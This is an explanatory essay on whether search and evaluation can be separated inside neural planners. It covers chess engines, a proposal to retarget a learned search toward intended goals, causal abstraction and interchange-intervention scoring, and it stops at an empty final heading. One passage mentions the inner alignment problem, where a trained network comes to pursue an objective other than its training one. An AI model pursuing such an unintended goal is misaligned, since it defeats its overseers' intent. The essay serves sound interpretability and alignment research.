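# Measuring how far search is separable from evaluation inside a neural network

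## Search, evaluation and the idea of redirecting a learned planner

Planning is choosing what to do by first working out what each option would lead to. Search is the computation that works out the outcomes of the available actions or plans, and evaluation scores those outcomes against a goal or a learned value. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) include both in their definition of planning, which is simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and then selecting the one with the greatest expected value.

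Some neural networks learn to plan even though nobody programmed a planning procedure into them. Whether search and evaluation remain distinct inside such a network is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. If the two are separable, an engineer could in principle change the network's goal while keeping its planning ability intact, which is called retargeting. Otherwise, giving the network a new goal means damaging the planner or training another one.

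### A program that keeps them apart

Ordinary game-playing programs cleanly separate search from evaluation. A chess program searches by building a tree, with the current position at the root, a branch for each legal move, and further branches for each reply. With K options at each of N steps, there are K^N sequences. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, produces about 1.5 million lines of play. Following them all to the end of the game is impractical. In *Adversarial Search*, a set of lecture notes from Brown University, Ewing and Greenwald (2026) describe the standard remedy, which is to stop at some depth and call a scoring function on the positions reached there. Their simplest scoring function for chess subtracts Black's material from White's, counting a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a knight or bishop as 3 and a pawn as 1.

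The program works backwards from those scores. Suppose White has two moves to choose from, and Black's three replies to the first lead to positions scoring 3, 2 and 1. Black will pick the 1, so that move is worth 1 to White. If the first reply the program examines after the second move scores 0, it can reject that move without examining the other replies, because Black can already hold White to 0 or less. Skipping branches this way is called alpha-beta pruning.

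The tree-building code doesn't refer to queens or pawns, so if the material count is replaced with a function that counts only White's pawns, the same code will choose moves that keep that count high. The search rule stays the same, but even here evaluation affects which branches the search visits, since pruning depends on the scores. Ewing and Greenwald also suggest using the scoring function to choose which moves to examine first.

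Stockfish, a free and very strong chess engine, once had exactly this kind of swap built in. In August 2020, as the announcement *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, the project added a small neural network that scores positions and kept the older handwritten scorer beside it. One option switched between them, and the same alpha-beta search used whichever was on. The network won by about 93 points on the Elo rating scale over 60,000 test games. (The handwritten scorer is gone now: the project's wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, dates its removal to August 2023.)

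The division between search and evaluation is a little less clean than the switch suggests. The network learned from evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", so its evaluation of a single position already reflects some search. According to the release notes for Stockfish 12, the jump in strength also came partly from retuning the whole engine around the new evaluation. The old search could run with the new evaluation, but it worked better after retuning.

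### Inside a trained network

Any scoring function in a trained network is part of the network's layers rather than a separate file. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, with one entry for each unit, or neuron. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the outputs are good, but it doesn't require each neuron to do a single job.

A simple planner decides whether to take a route that ends at a red or blue square. An instruction gives the colour wanted, and the planner takes the route exactly when the two colours match. Let s be the colour the route reaches and g the colour wanted, with blue as +1 and red as −1. Search works out s, and evaluation compares s with g. One network might hold s on its first neuron and g on its second, while another might hold s + g on the first and s − g on the second. Given a blue route and an instruction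 to find red, the first network's activations are (1, −1) and the second's are (0, 2).

Each neuron in the second network mixes search and goal. But half the sum of its two activations is s, and half their difference is g, so the two are as easy to separate as if each had its own neuron. A basis is the set of directions used to describe a layer's activations, and single neurons are only one choice. The same network therefore looks mixed in the neuron basis but separated in the basis of sum and difference.

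Real layers have hundreds or thousands of entries, and individual neurons are often the wrong unit for analyzing them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence from brains and artificial networks. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded the individually selective neurons and could still read task variables from the rest of the population. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the task. Some single units do have a clear meaning, though, and manipulating them changes what the network does. There is also no obvious replacement for neurons, because sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of directions from the activations, don't give a unique decomposition. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, which seems right, though it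 is easy to forget to do this when a method's results look good.

Two tools recur in this work. The first is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict some variable, such as s. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues, for example, point to models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require.

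In an intervention, researchers set an internal value by hand during a run and record what happens to the output. This can show that the output depends on that value, which a probe cannot. Researchers can still disagree about what the altered part does, partly because later components sometimes compensate for the change.

### Pointing the search at a new goal

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022), John Wentworth argued that good enough interpretability could tackle much of this problem directly. Researchers would first find the network's internal concept for the target people want it to have, such as what the user intends. They would then find its internal search process and rewire it, or set its input, so that it works toward that concept.

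The plan assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true (roughly, that trained systems end up with concepts that match ones humans use) and that training produces a search process which accepts more than one goal. Wentworth claims that if both assumptions hold, the inner alignment problem (the danger that a network trained on one objective comes to pursue a different one) disappears entirely.

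He acknowledged that several problems remain. Somebody must still choose the right target. The network may not already have a concept that matches it, in which case people would have to express the target in terms of the network's own concepts. The retargeting might need repeating throughout training, while the search is only partly formed. He also did not think the scheme was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

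In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. He was answering many readers who took "search" to mean generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. In his example, a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a gap in the calendar, because time is the tight constraint, and then picks whichever shop is near. The person never lists complete trips and ranks them.

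In this definition, Wentworth uses the evaluation of consequences to check that a search has done its job, and leaves open whether the search itself includes such a step. A general-purpose search therefore needs a place where the goal enters, but not necessarily anything like Stockfish's scorer. This is a weaker requirement than having cleanly separated search and evaluation modules, though it may be harder to find where the goal enters, since it could do so as constraints at many points in the network's computation.

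Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the most important objection here in the comments under the original post. He described two possible designs for a planning network. In one, the network contains a search routine, and other parts send it problems. In the other, the whole network is a search with a single goal. Shah asked why training wouldn't embed many goal-specific heuristics in the second design, since they would make the search more efficient and the search would never have to serve another goal.

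Both men were thinking of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* explores places in order of the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the steps remaining, called the heuristic. Suppose a planner starts in cell 5 of a nine-cell corridor, and the goal is always in cell 9 during training. A heuristic stored as "9 minus the cell number" is then exact. If the goal moves to cell 1 but the heuristic stays the same, the search examines cells 6, 7, 8 and 9 before it turns back, so it examines eight cells instead of the four it needed. The extra work is minor in a corridor, but where every step offers 35 options, it can keep the planner from finding a plan at all.

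Another commenter applied the worry to Stockfish. If its goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has, the tree search would still run, but the heuristics tuned for winning would no longer speed it up and its endgame tables would be useless. Finding equally good replacements would probably take a separate learning process.

Wentworth replied that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, if the walls of a maze are ignored, the shortest path between any two points is a straight line, and its length is a usable estimate of the real path's length. In this method, which he calls problem relaxation, a system drops some constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution to guide its work on the full one. Because the method is general, it can produce heuristics for goals the system has never had.

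He added that he had roughly the first of Shah's designs in mind. A search that finds a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by first finding routes to San Francisco or Sacramento already involves constantly setting new goals, so only the outermost goal would need replacing. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a smaller role.

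The reply meets only part of the objection. Straight-line distance works for every destination only if the network computes it from both its current position and its destination. In the corridor, the distance between the cell and *the goal* would carry over to a new goal, unlike "9 minus the cell number". But the two give identical answers while the goal stays in cell 9, so training on that goal alone can't reward the general version for being more accurate. Pressure toward the general version has to come from varied subproblems, as in the Seattle route, or from a preference for compact solutions, which Wentworth also invokes. How strongly either pressure acts on a given network is an empirical question. In one such test, *Searching for Goals* examined a small trained agent and found reflexes that were at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning.

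### Three meanings of "separable"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "separable", which can mean three things. The first is that search and evaluation sit in different places in the network. The second is that one can change either of them while the other keeps working. The third is that the search can work with an evaluation it wasn't trained with, which Wentworth's plan requires. The second meaning is the most useful to measure, and "separability" on its own refers here to how separable a network is in that sense.

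In the version of the two-colour planner with s and g on separate neurons, search and goal are in different places. Suppose this planner accepts a route whenever s × g is positive. Changing g from +1 to −1 makes it take red routes and refuse blue ones, as it should, so the goal can change while the search continues.

The search learned only to tell blue from red, so a green square might leave the first neuron at 0. The product of the two neurons would then be 0 whatever value we wrote into the second, and the planner would reject the green route because it accepts only positive products. The goal neuron would still be easy to find and edit, but no value would make the planner seek green.

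A graded answer to whether search is separable from evaluation in a network is more useful than a yes or no, provided it includes enough detail for someone else to check it. The yes-or-no answer can change with the basis, and separability can be partial, as with the corridor planner that reaches its new goal with twice the effort.

An answer to how far search is separable from evaluation has to specify a causal model, meaning a set of variables such as s and g and a rule for how each depends on the others. The model must predict what happens when someone sets one of the variables by hand. (Causal abstraction is the relation between a network and a simpler model that correctly predicts the effects of such interventions on it.) The answer also has to specify which descriptions of the activations are allowed. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that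 arbitrary nonlinear invertible maps can match any neural network to any algorithm, so without this restriction every network would count as separable. The answer has to specify the inputs too, since a planner that handles red and blue may fail on green. Finally, it needs a score, such as the share of interventions after which the network does what the causal model predicts.

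## Writing the separation claim as a causal model

We can test the claim that search is separate from evaluation once we write it as a causal model, which specifies the values each variable can take and the rules that connect the variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and apply the rules in order. To intervene on a variable, we replace its rule with a constant and leave the other rules unchanged.

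A neural network is already a causal model, with one variable per neuron. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights and activations account for everything it does. People can learn little from these details alone, so it is more useful to ask when a model with three or four variables accurately describes a network with thousands.

### Three models of the two-colour planner

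The two-colour planner has only four possible inputs (two route colours and two instructions), and at least three small models get all four right.

The factored model computes s from the route and g from the instruction, keeps them separate, and compares them at the end. The comparison, written [s = g], is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. The planner takes the route if the result is 1.

The fused model has a single intermediate variable, the match m, which is 1 when the route reaches the wanted colour and 0 otherwise. The output copies m. No intermediate variable records which colour the route reached.

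In the goal-specific model, g is also an input to the search. The planner scans the route for the colour it is told to find, blue or red. Here s is that colour if the scan finds it and 0 if it doesn't. The output is again [s = g].

Copying an internal value from one run into another distinguishes these models, which observing the planner's choices never can. In the first run the route is blue and red is wanted; in the second the route is red and blue is wanted. Both end in a refusal. We then rerun the first with its search variable (s, or m in the fused model) replaced by the value from the second. In the factored model, the first run now has s = −1 and g = −1, so the planner takes the route. In the fused model, the variable is 0 in both runs, so the planner still refuses. In the goal-specific model, the second run scanned for blue and found none, so the copied value is 0 and the planner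 still refuses.

Copying from a run where the route is blue and blue is wanted gives a different pattern. The factored planner already had s = +1, so nothing changes. The fused planner's m goes from 0 to 1, and the planner takes the route. The goal-specific planner receives s = +1 while g is −1, so it does not take the route.

| Model | Value copied from "red route, blue wanted" | Value copied from "blue route, blue wanted" |
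|---|---|---|
| Factored | takes the route | refuses |
| Fused | refuses | takes the route |
| Goal-specific | refuses | refuses |

Two refusals combine into an acceptance only if the planner stores its search result in a form that a different goal can use. Changing g alone is a weaker test than it looks. On a red route with blue wanted, switching g to red makes the factored planner take the route, but it does the same to the goal-specific planner, because the search simply runs again for red. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to switch g while holding s at its old value. Then only the factored planner takes the route. (An engineer who just wants to switch between goals the planner already knows might be happy with either.)

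### Matching the model to the network

None of this works until we know which part of the network is s. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use a function τ that turns each complete state of a detailed model into a complete state of a simpler one. There are then two ways to find out what an intervention does. An experimenter can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state with τ. Or the experimenter can translate the intervention first and run the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if both ways give the same answer for every input x and every permitted intervention i:

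τ(network(x, i)) = model(x′, ω(i))

Here x′ is the model's version of the input and ω(i) is its version of the intervention.

In the planner with s on its first neuron and g on its second, the activations are (1, −1) when the route is blue and red is wanted. Writing −1 into the first neuron gives (−1, −1), and the planner takes the route. τ maps this result to s = −1, g = −1, route taken. The factored model gives the same answer: if we start with s = +1 and g = −1 and set s to −1, [s = g] becomes 1, so the route is taken.

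The experimenter can't choose ω freely, because τ fixes it. An intervention on the network counts as "set s to −1" only if the network states it allows translate into all the model states where s is −1 and no others. The other planner stores s + g and s − g. Fixing its first neuron at 0 leaves two possible states, (0, 2) and (0, −2), which translate into "blue route, red wanted" and "red route, blue wanted". No setting of s alone or g alone allows exactly that pair, so the intervention has no counterpart in the factored model.

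Beckers and Halpern's definition is strict because a looser one can fail to distinguish models with different causal structures. In their example, one variable copies another in the first model, and the two are unrelated in the second. If the modeller may pick ω separately and only ever sets the unrelated variables to equal values, each model counts as a faithful transformation of the other.

"Separate" suggests an even stronger claim, that s and g each have their own part of the network. A constructive abstraction requires this. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the simple model and one for leftovers, and computes each of the simple model's variables from its own group alone. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters respond to two advertisements, and the simple model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups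 of 33. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models, but changing a single voter's vote has no counterpart in the simple model because it sets only part of a group's total. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied this definition to neural networks.

In another of their examples, the detailed model has an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the simple one has its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Both energies depend on the mass, so the detailed model's variables can't be divided into non-overlapping groups, one for each energy. The simple model remains usable if the experimenter always sets velocity, height and mass together, but it then has no intervention that sets only one of the energies. The same problem would arise if s and g both depended on one neuron.

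Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, an abstraction that provides a counterpart for every intervention on the simple model must be constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of such abstractions that aren't constructive. So being able to set every variable in the simple model doesn't guarantee that each variable has its own neurons.

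A group may also hold more detail than its variable needs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network by hand that tests whether two numbers are equal. One neuron computes the first number minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. A fused planner could compare s and g this way, and its two neurons would read (0, 0) for a match, (2, 0) for a blue route when red is wanted, and (0, 2) for a red route when blue is wanted. The map to m gives (2, 0) and (0, 2) the same value, which is legitimate only if the rest of the network also responds to them in the same way.

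The planner that stores s + g and s − g has no constructive abstraction to the factored model as it stands, because each neuron depends on both variables. It has one if we first re-describe the two activations as half their sum and half their difference, which equal s and g. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this kind of invertible re-description a translation.

### Grain, time and inputs

The same network can fit different causal models, partly because a model can divide the network more or less finely. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe two extremes, a model with one variable that computes the whole output in a single step and a model with a variable for each neuron. They conclude that a network's interpretation can't be unique, because it depends on the variables chosen.

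The practical choices for a planner lie in between. One variable could represent a whole plan and its outcome, but with 35 moves available at each step and four moves of lookahead, it would need about 1.5 million values. A model could instead have one variable for each of the 35 candidate moves, or one for each square of the board, recording whether the plan passes through that square.

Geiger and colleagues show that dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable are enough to turn a detailed model into any coarser one. To show why a coarser model is sometimes better, they borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because a target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. For the same reason, s should probably not distinguish shades of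 blue if the planner's choices don't depend on them.

A planner can be factored at a coarse grain but goal-specific at a fine grain. Suppose the route has four squares, A to D, any of which may contain a wall, and the planner checks one square per step. It checks them from A to D when told to find blue, and from D to A when told to find red. In both cases, it has checked every square after four steps, and s is the colour at the end of the route, or 0 if there is a wall.

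This planner is factored at the level of whole routes, because the instruction doesn't affect s, and an s copied from a run where blue is wanted still works in a run where red is wanted. But the planner is goal-specific at the level of squares, because after two steps it has checked A and B under one instruction and C and D under the other.

The two models don't contradict each other, because they don't disagree about the same intervention. Setting g in the coarse model means setting it for the whole run. Changing the instruction after two steps, like changing a single voter, has no counterpart in the coarse model. The fine model can represent that change, and it predicts a planning error. If the instruction changes from blue to red halfway, the planner checks A and B, then B and A again, and misses a wall at C. The coarse description is therefore reliable for replacing the goal before planning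 starts, but not for editing it during planning.

A coarse description can still be wrong. If working backwards made the planner miss walls on some routes even without an interruption, the instruction would affect s, and the coarse factored model would be false.

The result also depends on which layer is tested, or which step in a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Any network that receives the route and the instruction through separate inputs keeps them separate at the start, and only the decision remains at the output. So almost any planner keeps the two separate at some point and combines them later. The separation claim shows little at the input, because the map from pixels to s would have to trace the route itself and so do the search for the network. The claim is worth testing at a layer where the network has already computed s but still represents g separately.

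A model can also merge steps. Geiger and colleagues do this with bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. They drop the comparisons, merge all the values that each position takes over time into one variable, and keep only the final value. The resulting model has one variable for each entry of the sorted list and no intermediate steps. A network that refines its plan over many steps could be reduced to a single s in the same way, but the resulting model would not show what happens if someone intervenes partway through.

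The last choice is which inputs to include in the test. If the instruction always asks for blue, g never changes, and s and m carry the same information about whether to take the route. All three models then predict the same result for every possible swap. This is true of the corridor planner whose goal was always in cell 9, so testing it on its training inputs could not show whether its search is factored. In an extreme case given by Beckers and Halpern, with one input and no intervention except leaving the model alone, two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other under the loosest definition they consider. Testing the factored model requires inputs in which the route and the goal vary independently.

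### Exact and approximate agreement

A trained network is unlikely to match a three-variable model exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that such mismatches are normal in science. For example, the ideal gas law is slightly wrong about real gases but extremely useful for predicting and controlling them.

The approximate version of the definition measures how far apart the two answers are for each intervention, then combines the distances into one number. In Geiger and colleagues' general form, the researcher chooses a distance measure, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarise the results, such as the mean. Beckers and colleagues take the maximum instead, so the score reflects the worst case.

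The choice can change the verdict on the two-colour planner. With four inputs, there are 16 ways to copy the search variable from one run into another, counting copies of a run into itself. Suppose we test a goal-specific planner against the factored model and count an error of 1 whenever its decision differs from the model's prediction. It errs on 4 of the 16 copies, so its average error is 0.25 and its worst-case error is 1. A fused planner, with its m neurons treated as s, errs on 8.

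All of these errors come from swaps between runs with different goals. If only one swap in ten is of that kind, the goal-specific planner's average error drops to 0.05, although the planner is unchanged. The worst-case error stays at 1 however rare those swaps are, provided the test includes them. But it would also be 1 for a factored planner that made one mistake in a million swaps, and sampling can't establish that the worst-case error is low. Averages are much easier to estimate. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, report that their error measure can settle with as few as 30 sampled interventions. For separability, the sensible compromise is probably to report the average error separately for swaps between different goals.

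The leftover neurons need testing too, because their irrelevance is an empirical claim and a planner might have a second copy of g among them. Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, using explanations they knew to be correct and deliberately broken versions of them. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished the two, and only when the test also intervened on the leftover variables. They add that even a perfect score on swaps like the ones above doesn't establish an abstraction, because the score depends only on the output and the variables in between may still disagree with the causal model.

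### What the mapping explains

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, a network implements a computation when the computation's causal model is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. The most direct way a mapping like this contributes to an explanation is by providing control. It specifies an operation on the network that sets s and is guaranteed to leave g unchanged.

It also helps explain mistakes. In their view, a part of a network represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the network uses the information, and the part can get it wrong. Suppose the planner treats dark blue squares as red, and so takes a dark blue route when the instruction asks for red. The factored model explains the error by saying that s had the wrong value. But a model in which s = −1 means "red or dark blue" fits the network exactly, and under that model the planner's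 search made no mistake.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler model may be the better explanation even if it fits less well. If they are right, an approximate abstraction may be preferable even when an exact one is available, because requiring an exact fit can mean treating the network's errors as correct behavior.

A causal model is most valuable for the predictions it lets us make. In their example, a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child works in these steps, they should also be able to do the task with arrows in place of faces, as long as they can tell up from down. Likewise, if the two-colour planner has a general comparison of s with g, it should handle green once both variables can take green as a value. If it fails, its comparison is specific to red and blue.

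A causal model can predict a network's behavior perfectly even when setting one of the model's variables requires rewiring the network. For example, a planner might store g on one neuron and the match on another, as +1 or −1, with an output that depends only on the match neuron. Since s equals g times the match, an invertible translation turns this pair into s and g, and the factored model fits perfectly. But to set s to blue, the experimenter has to rewire the match neuron so that it copies the g neuron. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with the same structure, where setting one variable also means replacing rules inside the circuit.

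They accept that such a system implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the control is real. But they doubt that this explains much, since a description so unlike how the system works is a poor guide to new inputs. The minimal sense also excludes very little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network implements any algorithm if there is no limit on the translations. Retargeting needs the more demanding sense, because an engineer who gives a planner a new goal relies on the causal model being right about an untested case.

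## Choosing the basis and the permitted maps

Separability depends on the basis, as the example of the planner that stores sums and differences showed. Researchers can handle this by trying every rotation of the axes and reporting the best result. It is harder to decide which maps beyond rotations to allow.

### One layer in two bases

That planner (network 1 from here on) has two neurons, h1 = s + g and h2 = s − g, where s is the route's colour and g is the wanted colour. It takes the route exactly when h2 = 0.

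An interchange intervention copies a value from one run (the source) into another (the base), as in the previous section. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. When we copy g, the factored model predicts that the network will take the route if the base's s equals the source's g. We weight all 16 pairs of base and source equally.

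If we match g to h1, the copy never changes the decision, because the output doesn't depend on h1. The model's prediction is still correct whenever both runs have the same target colour, which is 8 pairs out of 16, so the IIA is 50%. If we match g to h2 instead, the base run makes the source's decision. That agrees with the prediction whenever the two routes reach the same colour, which is again 8 pairs out of 16.

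We now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that only s changes along one new axis and only g changes along the other. To copy g, we take half the difference between the two neurons' values in the source, keep half their sum from the base, and convert back to neuron values. The second neuron now holds the base's s minus the source's g, which is 0 exactly when the factored model predicts that the network takes the route. All 16 copies match the factored model's predictions, so the IIA is 100%.

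In one of these pairs, the base has a blue route and a red goal, which gives activations (0, 2), and the source has a red route and a blue goal, which gives (0, −2). With the source's goal, the base should take its blue route. Copying h1 leaves the activations at (0, 2) and copying h2 changes them to (0, −2), so the network does not take the route in either case. Copying g along the rotated axis gives (2, 0), and the network takes the route.

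Copying a part that does nothing also scores 50%, so that score doesn't mean the network is half separable. The eight copies between runs with different goals are more informative. Copying h1 gives the right result in none of them, copying h2 in four, and copying the rotated axis in all eight.

The best score over all rotations doesn't depend on the starting basis. Rotating network 1's activations beforehand could change the neuron scores, but the best rotation would still reach 100%, because two rotations in a row make another rotation. The same holds for invertible linear maps. So "some rotation separates s from g in this layer" is a fact about the network itself, while "its neurons separate s from g" also depends on the basis chosen for the activations.

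### Two causal models that both fit

The fused model, whose only variable is the match m between the two colours, also fits network 1. We map m to h2, reading 0 as a match and 2 or −2 as a mismatch. Copying h2 from the source to the base gives the base the source's decision, as the fused model predicts, so its IIA is also 100%. Both rival models can score perfectly on the same two neurons because the factored test copies along the g axis, while the fused test copies h2.

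The fused model is guaranteed a perfect score if the layer determines the network's decision, because the model's only variable is that decision and copying the whole layer copies the decision too. This is the coarse extreme that Sun and Toneva describe. The fused claim also says that the network stores nothing except the match, which this score doesn't test. To support that part, a researcher would have to show that the factored model fails. It does fail for a planner whose layer holds only m. Copying m gives the base the source's decision, and the factored model's IIA stays at 50%. Evidence about separability therefore has to come from how well the factored model does.

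Larger networks are ambiguous in the same way. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Sun and Toneva treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for saying that a network uses an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under matching interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

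### The ladder of permitted maps

An alignment map is the invertible function that converts a layer's activations to new coordinates before a copy and converts them back afterwards. The usual classes of map are nested, and each reflects a view of how networks store information.

The most restrictive option lets the researcher choose only which neurons to copy. This suits the privileged bases hypothesis, which holds that individual neurons are the natural units. Rotations are less restrictive and suit the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information along directions, or in flat subspaces made up of several directions. Because a rotation preserves lengths and right angles, different variables must occupy perpendicular directions. A general invertible linear map drops that requirement. It also lets the researcher read a variable along one direction and write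 the new value along another. Nonlinear bijections are the least restrictive, since they can bend and fold the space in any way that can be undone. They suit the view that networks may store information in curved or otherwise irregular shapes.

The second rung is enough for Network 1, but a planner from the previous section separates all four rungs. This planner stores g on one neuron and the match, as +1 or −1, on the other. Suppose it takes the route when the match neuron is positive. The table gives the best IIA for copying g when one coordinate of the re-described layer is allowed to change.

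| Permitted maps | Network 1 | Planner storing g and the match |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 50% | 50% |
| Rotations | 100% | 62.5% |
| Invertible linear maps | 100% | 75% |
| Nonlinear bijections | 100% | 100% |

For the second planner, one of the best linear maps keeps g as the first coordinate and uses the match minus g as the second. If we copy g and hold the second coordinate fixed, the match neuron moves by the same amount as g. The decision then comes out right for every blue route, and for red routes when the goal stays the same, which makes 12 pairs out of 16. The map has raised the score by tying the direction that carries g to one that steers the output. (*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can find such pathways, including one that makes a subject's gender control a verb's number.)

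The nonlinear map flips the sign of the match neuron whenever g is negative, so the second coordinate becomes s, which equals g times the match. We can then copy g while holding s fixed. When the map converts back, it multiplies g by s and writes the product to the match neuron. Every decision is then correct, but the map has done the comparison, and the rest of the network still only checks whether one neuron is positive. In network 1, the map only adds and subtracts, and the network itself tests whether the two colours agree.

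Some trained networks need more than the simplest kind of map, which matches parts of an algorithm to sets of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (same or different). Researchers could not match the obvious algorithm to sets of its neurons, but they could after rotating a hidden layer.

### Why unrestricted maps prove nothing

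The result that unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to almost any network comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues. It rests on five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output, with no tie for first place.
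- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The fit covers interventions that copy values the network produces, either on some input or after earlier interventions of this kind. These are the interventions researchers normally use.

The two-colour planner illustrates the idea of the proof. We can number its four possible runs from 1 to 4 and choose a map that sends the activations of run 3 to the pair (3, 3), those of run 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate then identifies the whole run, so we can call the first one g and use it to look up that run's target colour, and use the second to look up where the route led. Both values are correct when there is no intervention.

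If we copy the first coordinate from run 2 into run 3, we get (2, 3), which no input produces. The map has to convert this pair back into some activation, but the network's ordinary behavior doesn't restrict which one. Since the pair identifies both runs, we can work out what the factored model predicts and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. With infinitely many inputs, we also need to avoid choosing the same activation twice. The third condition gives one activation with the right output, and because the network is continuous, nearby activations have that output too. There are uncountably many of these activations and only countably many mixtures, so each mixture can have its own activation.

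The planner's 16 pairs are four runs copied into themselves and 12 mixtures, so the map is in effect a lookup table with 12 entries. The same construction works for the fused model or any other algorithm that gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The second condition matters most. If a layer keeps only the match, four inputs produce only two activations, and no map can recover g from them. But real layers rarely discard that much. Sutter and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct. In a small trained network, they found no two identical activations among 1,280,000 inputs.

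### What trained maps found in untrained networks

By the theorem, a suitable map exists, but it may be impossible to find from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: selections of neurons, linear maps equivalent in power to rotations, and reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear but easy to invert. They scored the maps on copies held out from training.

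One task was hierarchical equality, which means deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Each object was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. The first algorithm tested works out whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two answers. With linear maps, its IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer held the two answers in a usable form there. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was near its maximum in every layer. A researcher looking for where a planner keeps its search result could therefore get different answers from linear and nonlinear maps.

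They then tried the same algorithm on untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached more than 80%. Simpler maps scored poorly at first and improved as the network trained.

The results were even starker with language models. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". This task is called indirect object identification. The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They used models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two larger models ever learned the task. (In a repeat with five differently seeded versions of the largest model, the maps failed on one version that had learned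 it, probably because the map itself trained badly.)

The simplest map that works is more informative than the best score any map can reach. The largest model began to get the task right at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight nonlinear layers was almost perfect from before training to the end, so its score did not show that the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect as training went on, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

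The algorithm that stores a copy of the first object did not fit, staying near 50% on hierarchical equality with all three kinds of map. The nonlinear map could memorise 1,000 examples, with more than 99% IIA on them, but it never passed 55% on the full training set of 1,280,000. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude from these experiments that even multilayered reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. This is true for this algorithm, but the successes on the other algorithms show that it isn't true in general.

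The experiment most relevant to separability used a task that two algorithms can solve. The network has to say whether A and B are both true or B and C are both true, where A, B and C are each a comparison of two inputs. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", while the other computes B and, separately, "A or C". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, so they knew which algorithm each network used.

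With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored essentially perfectly in both networks, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored close to perfectly in both networks, so a researcher who used only nonlinear maps could not have told which algorithm either network had been trained to use. But the linear maps had an advantage because the training method had placed the variables on particular neurons. The experiment doesn't show that linear maps would succeed in a network trained without that constraint.

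### Three ways to make the score mean something again

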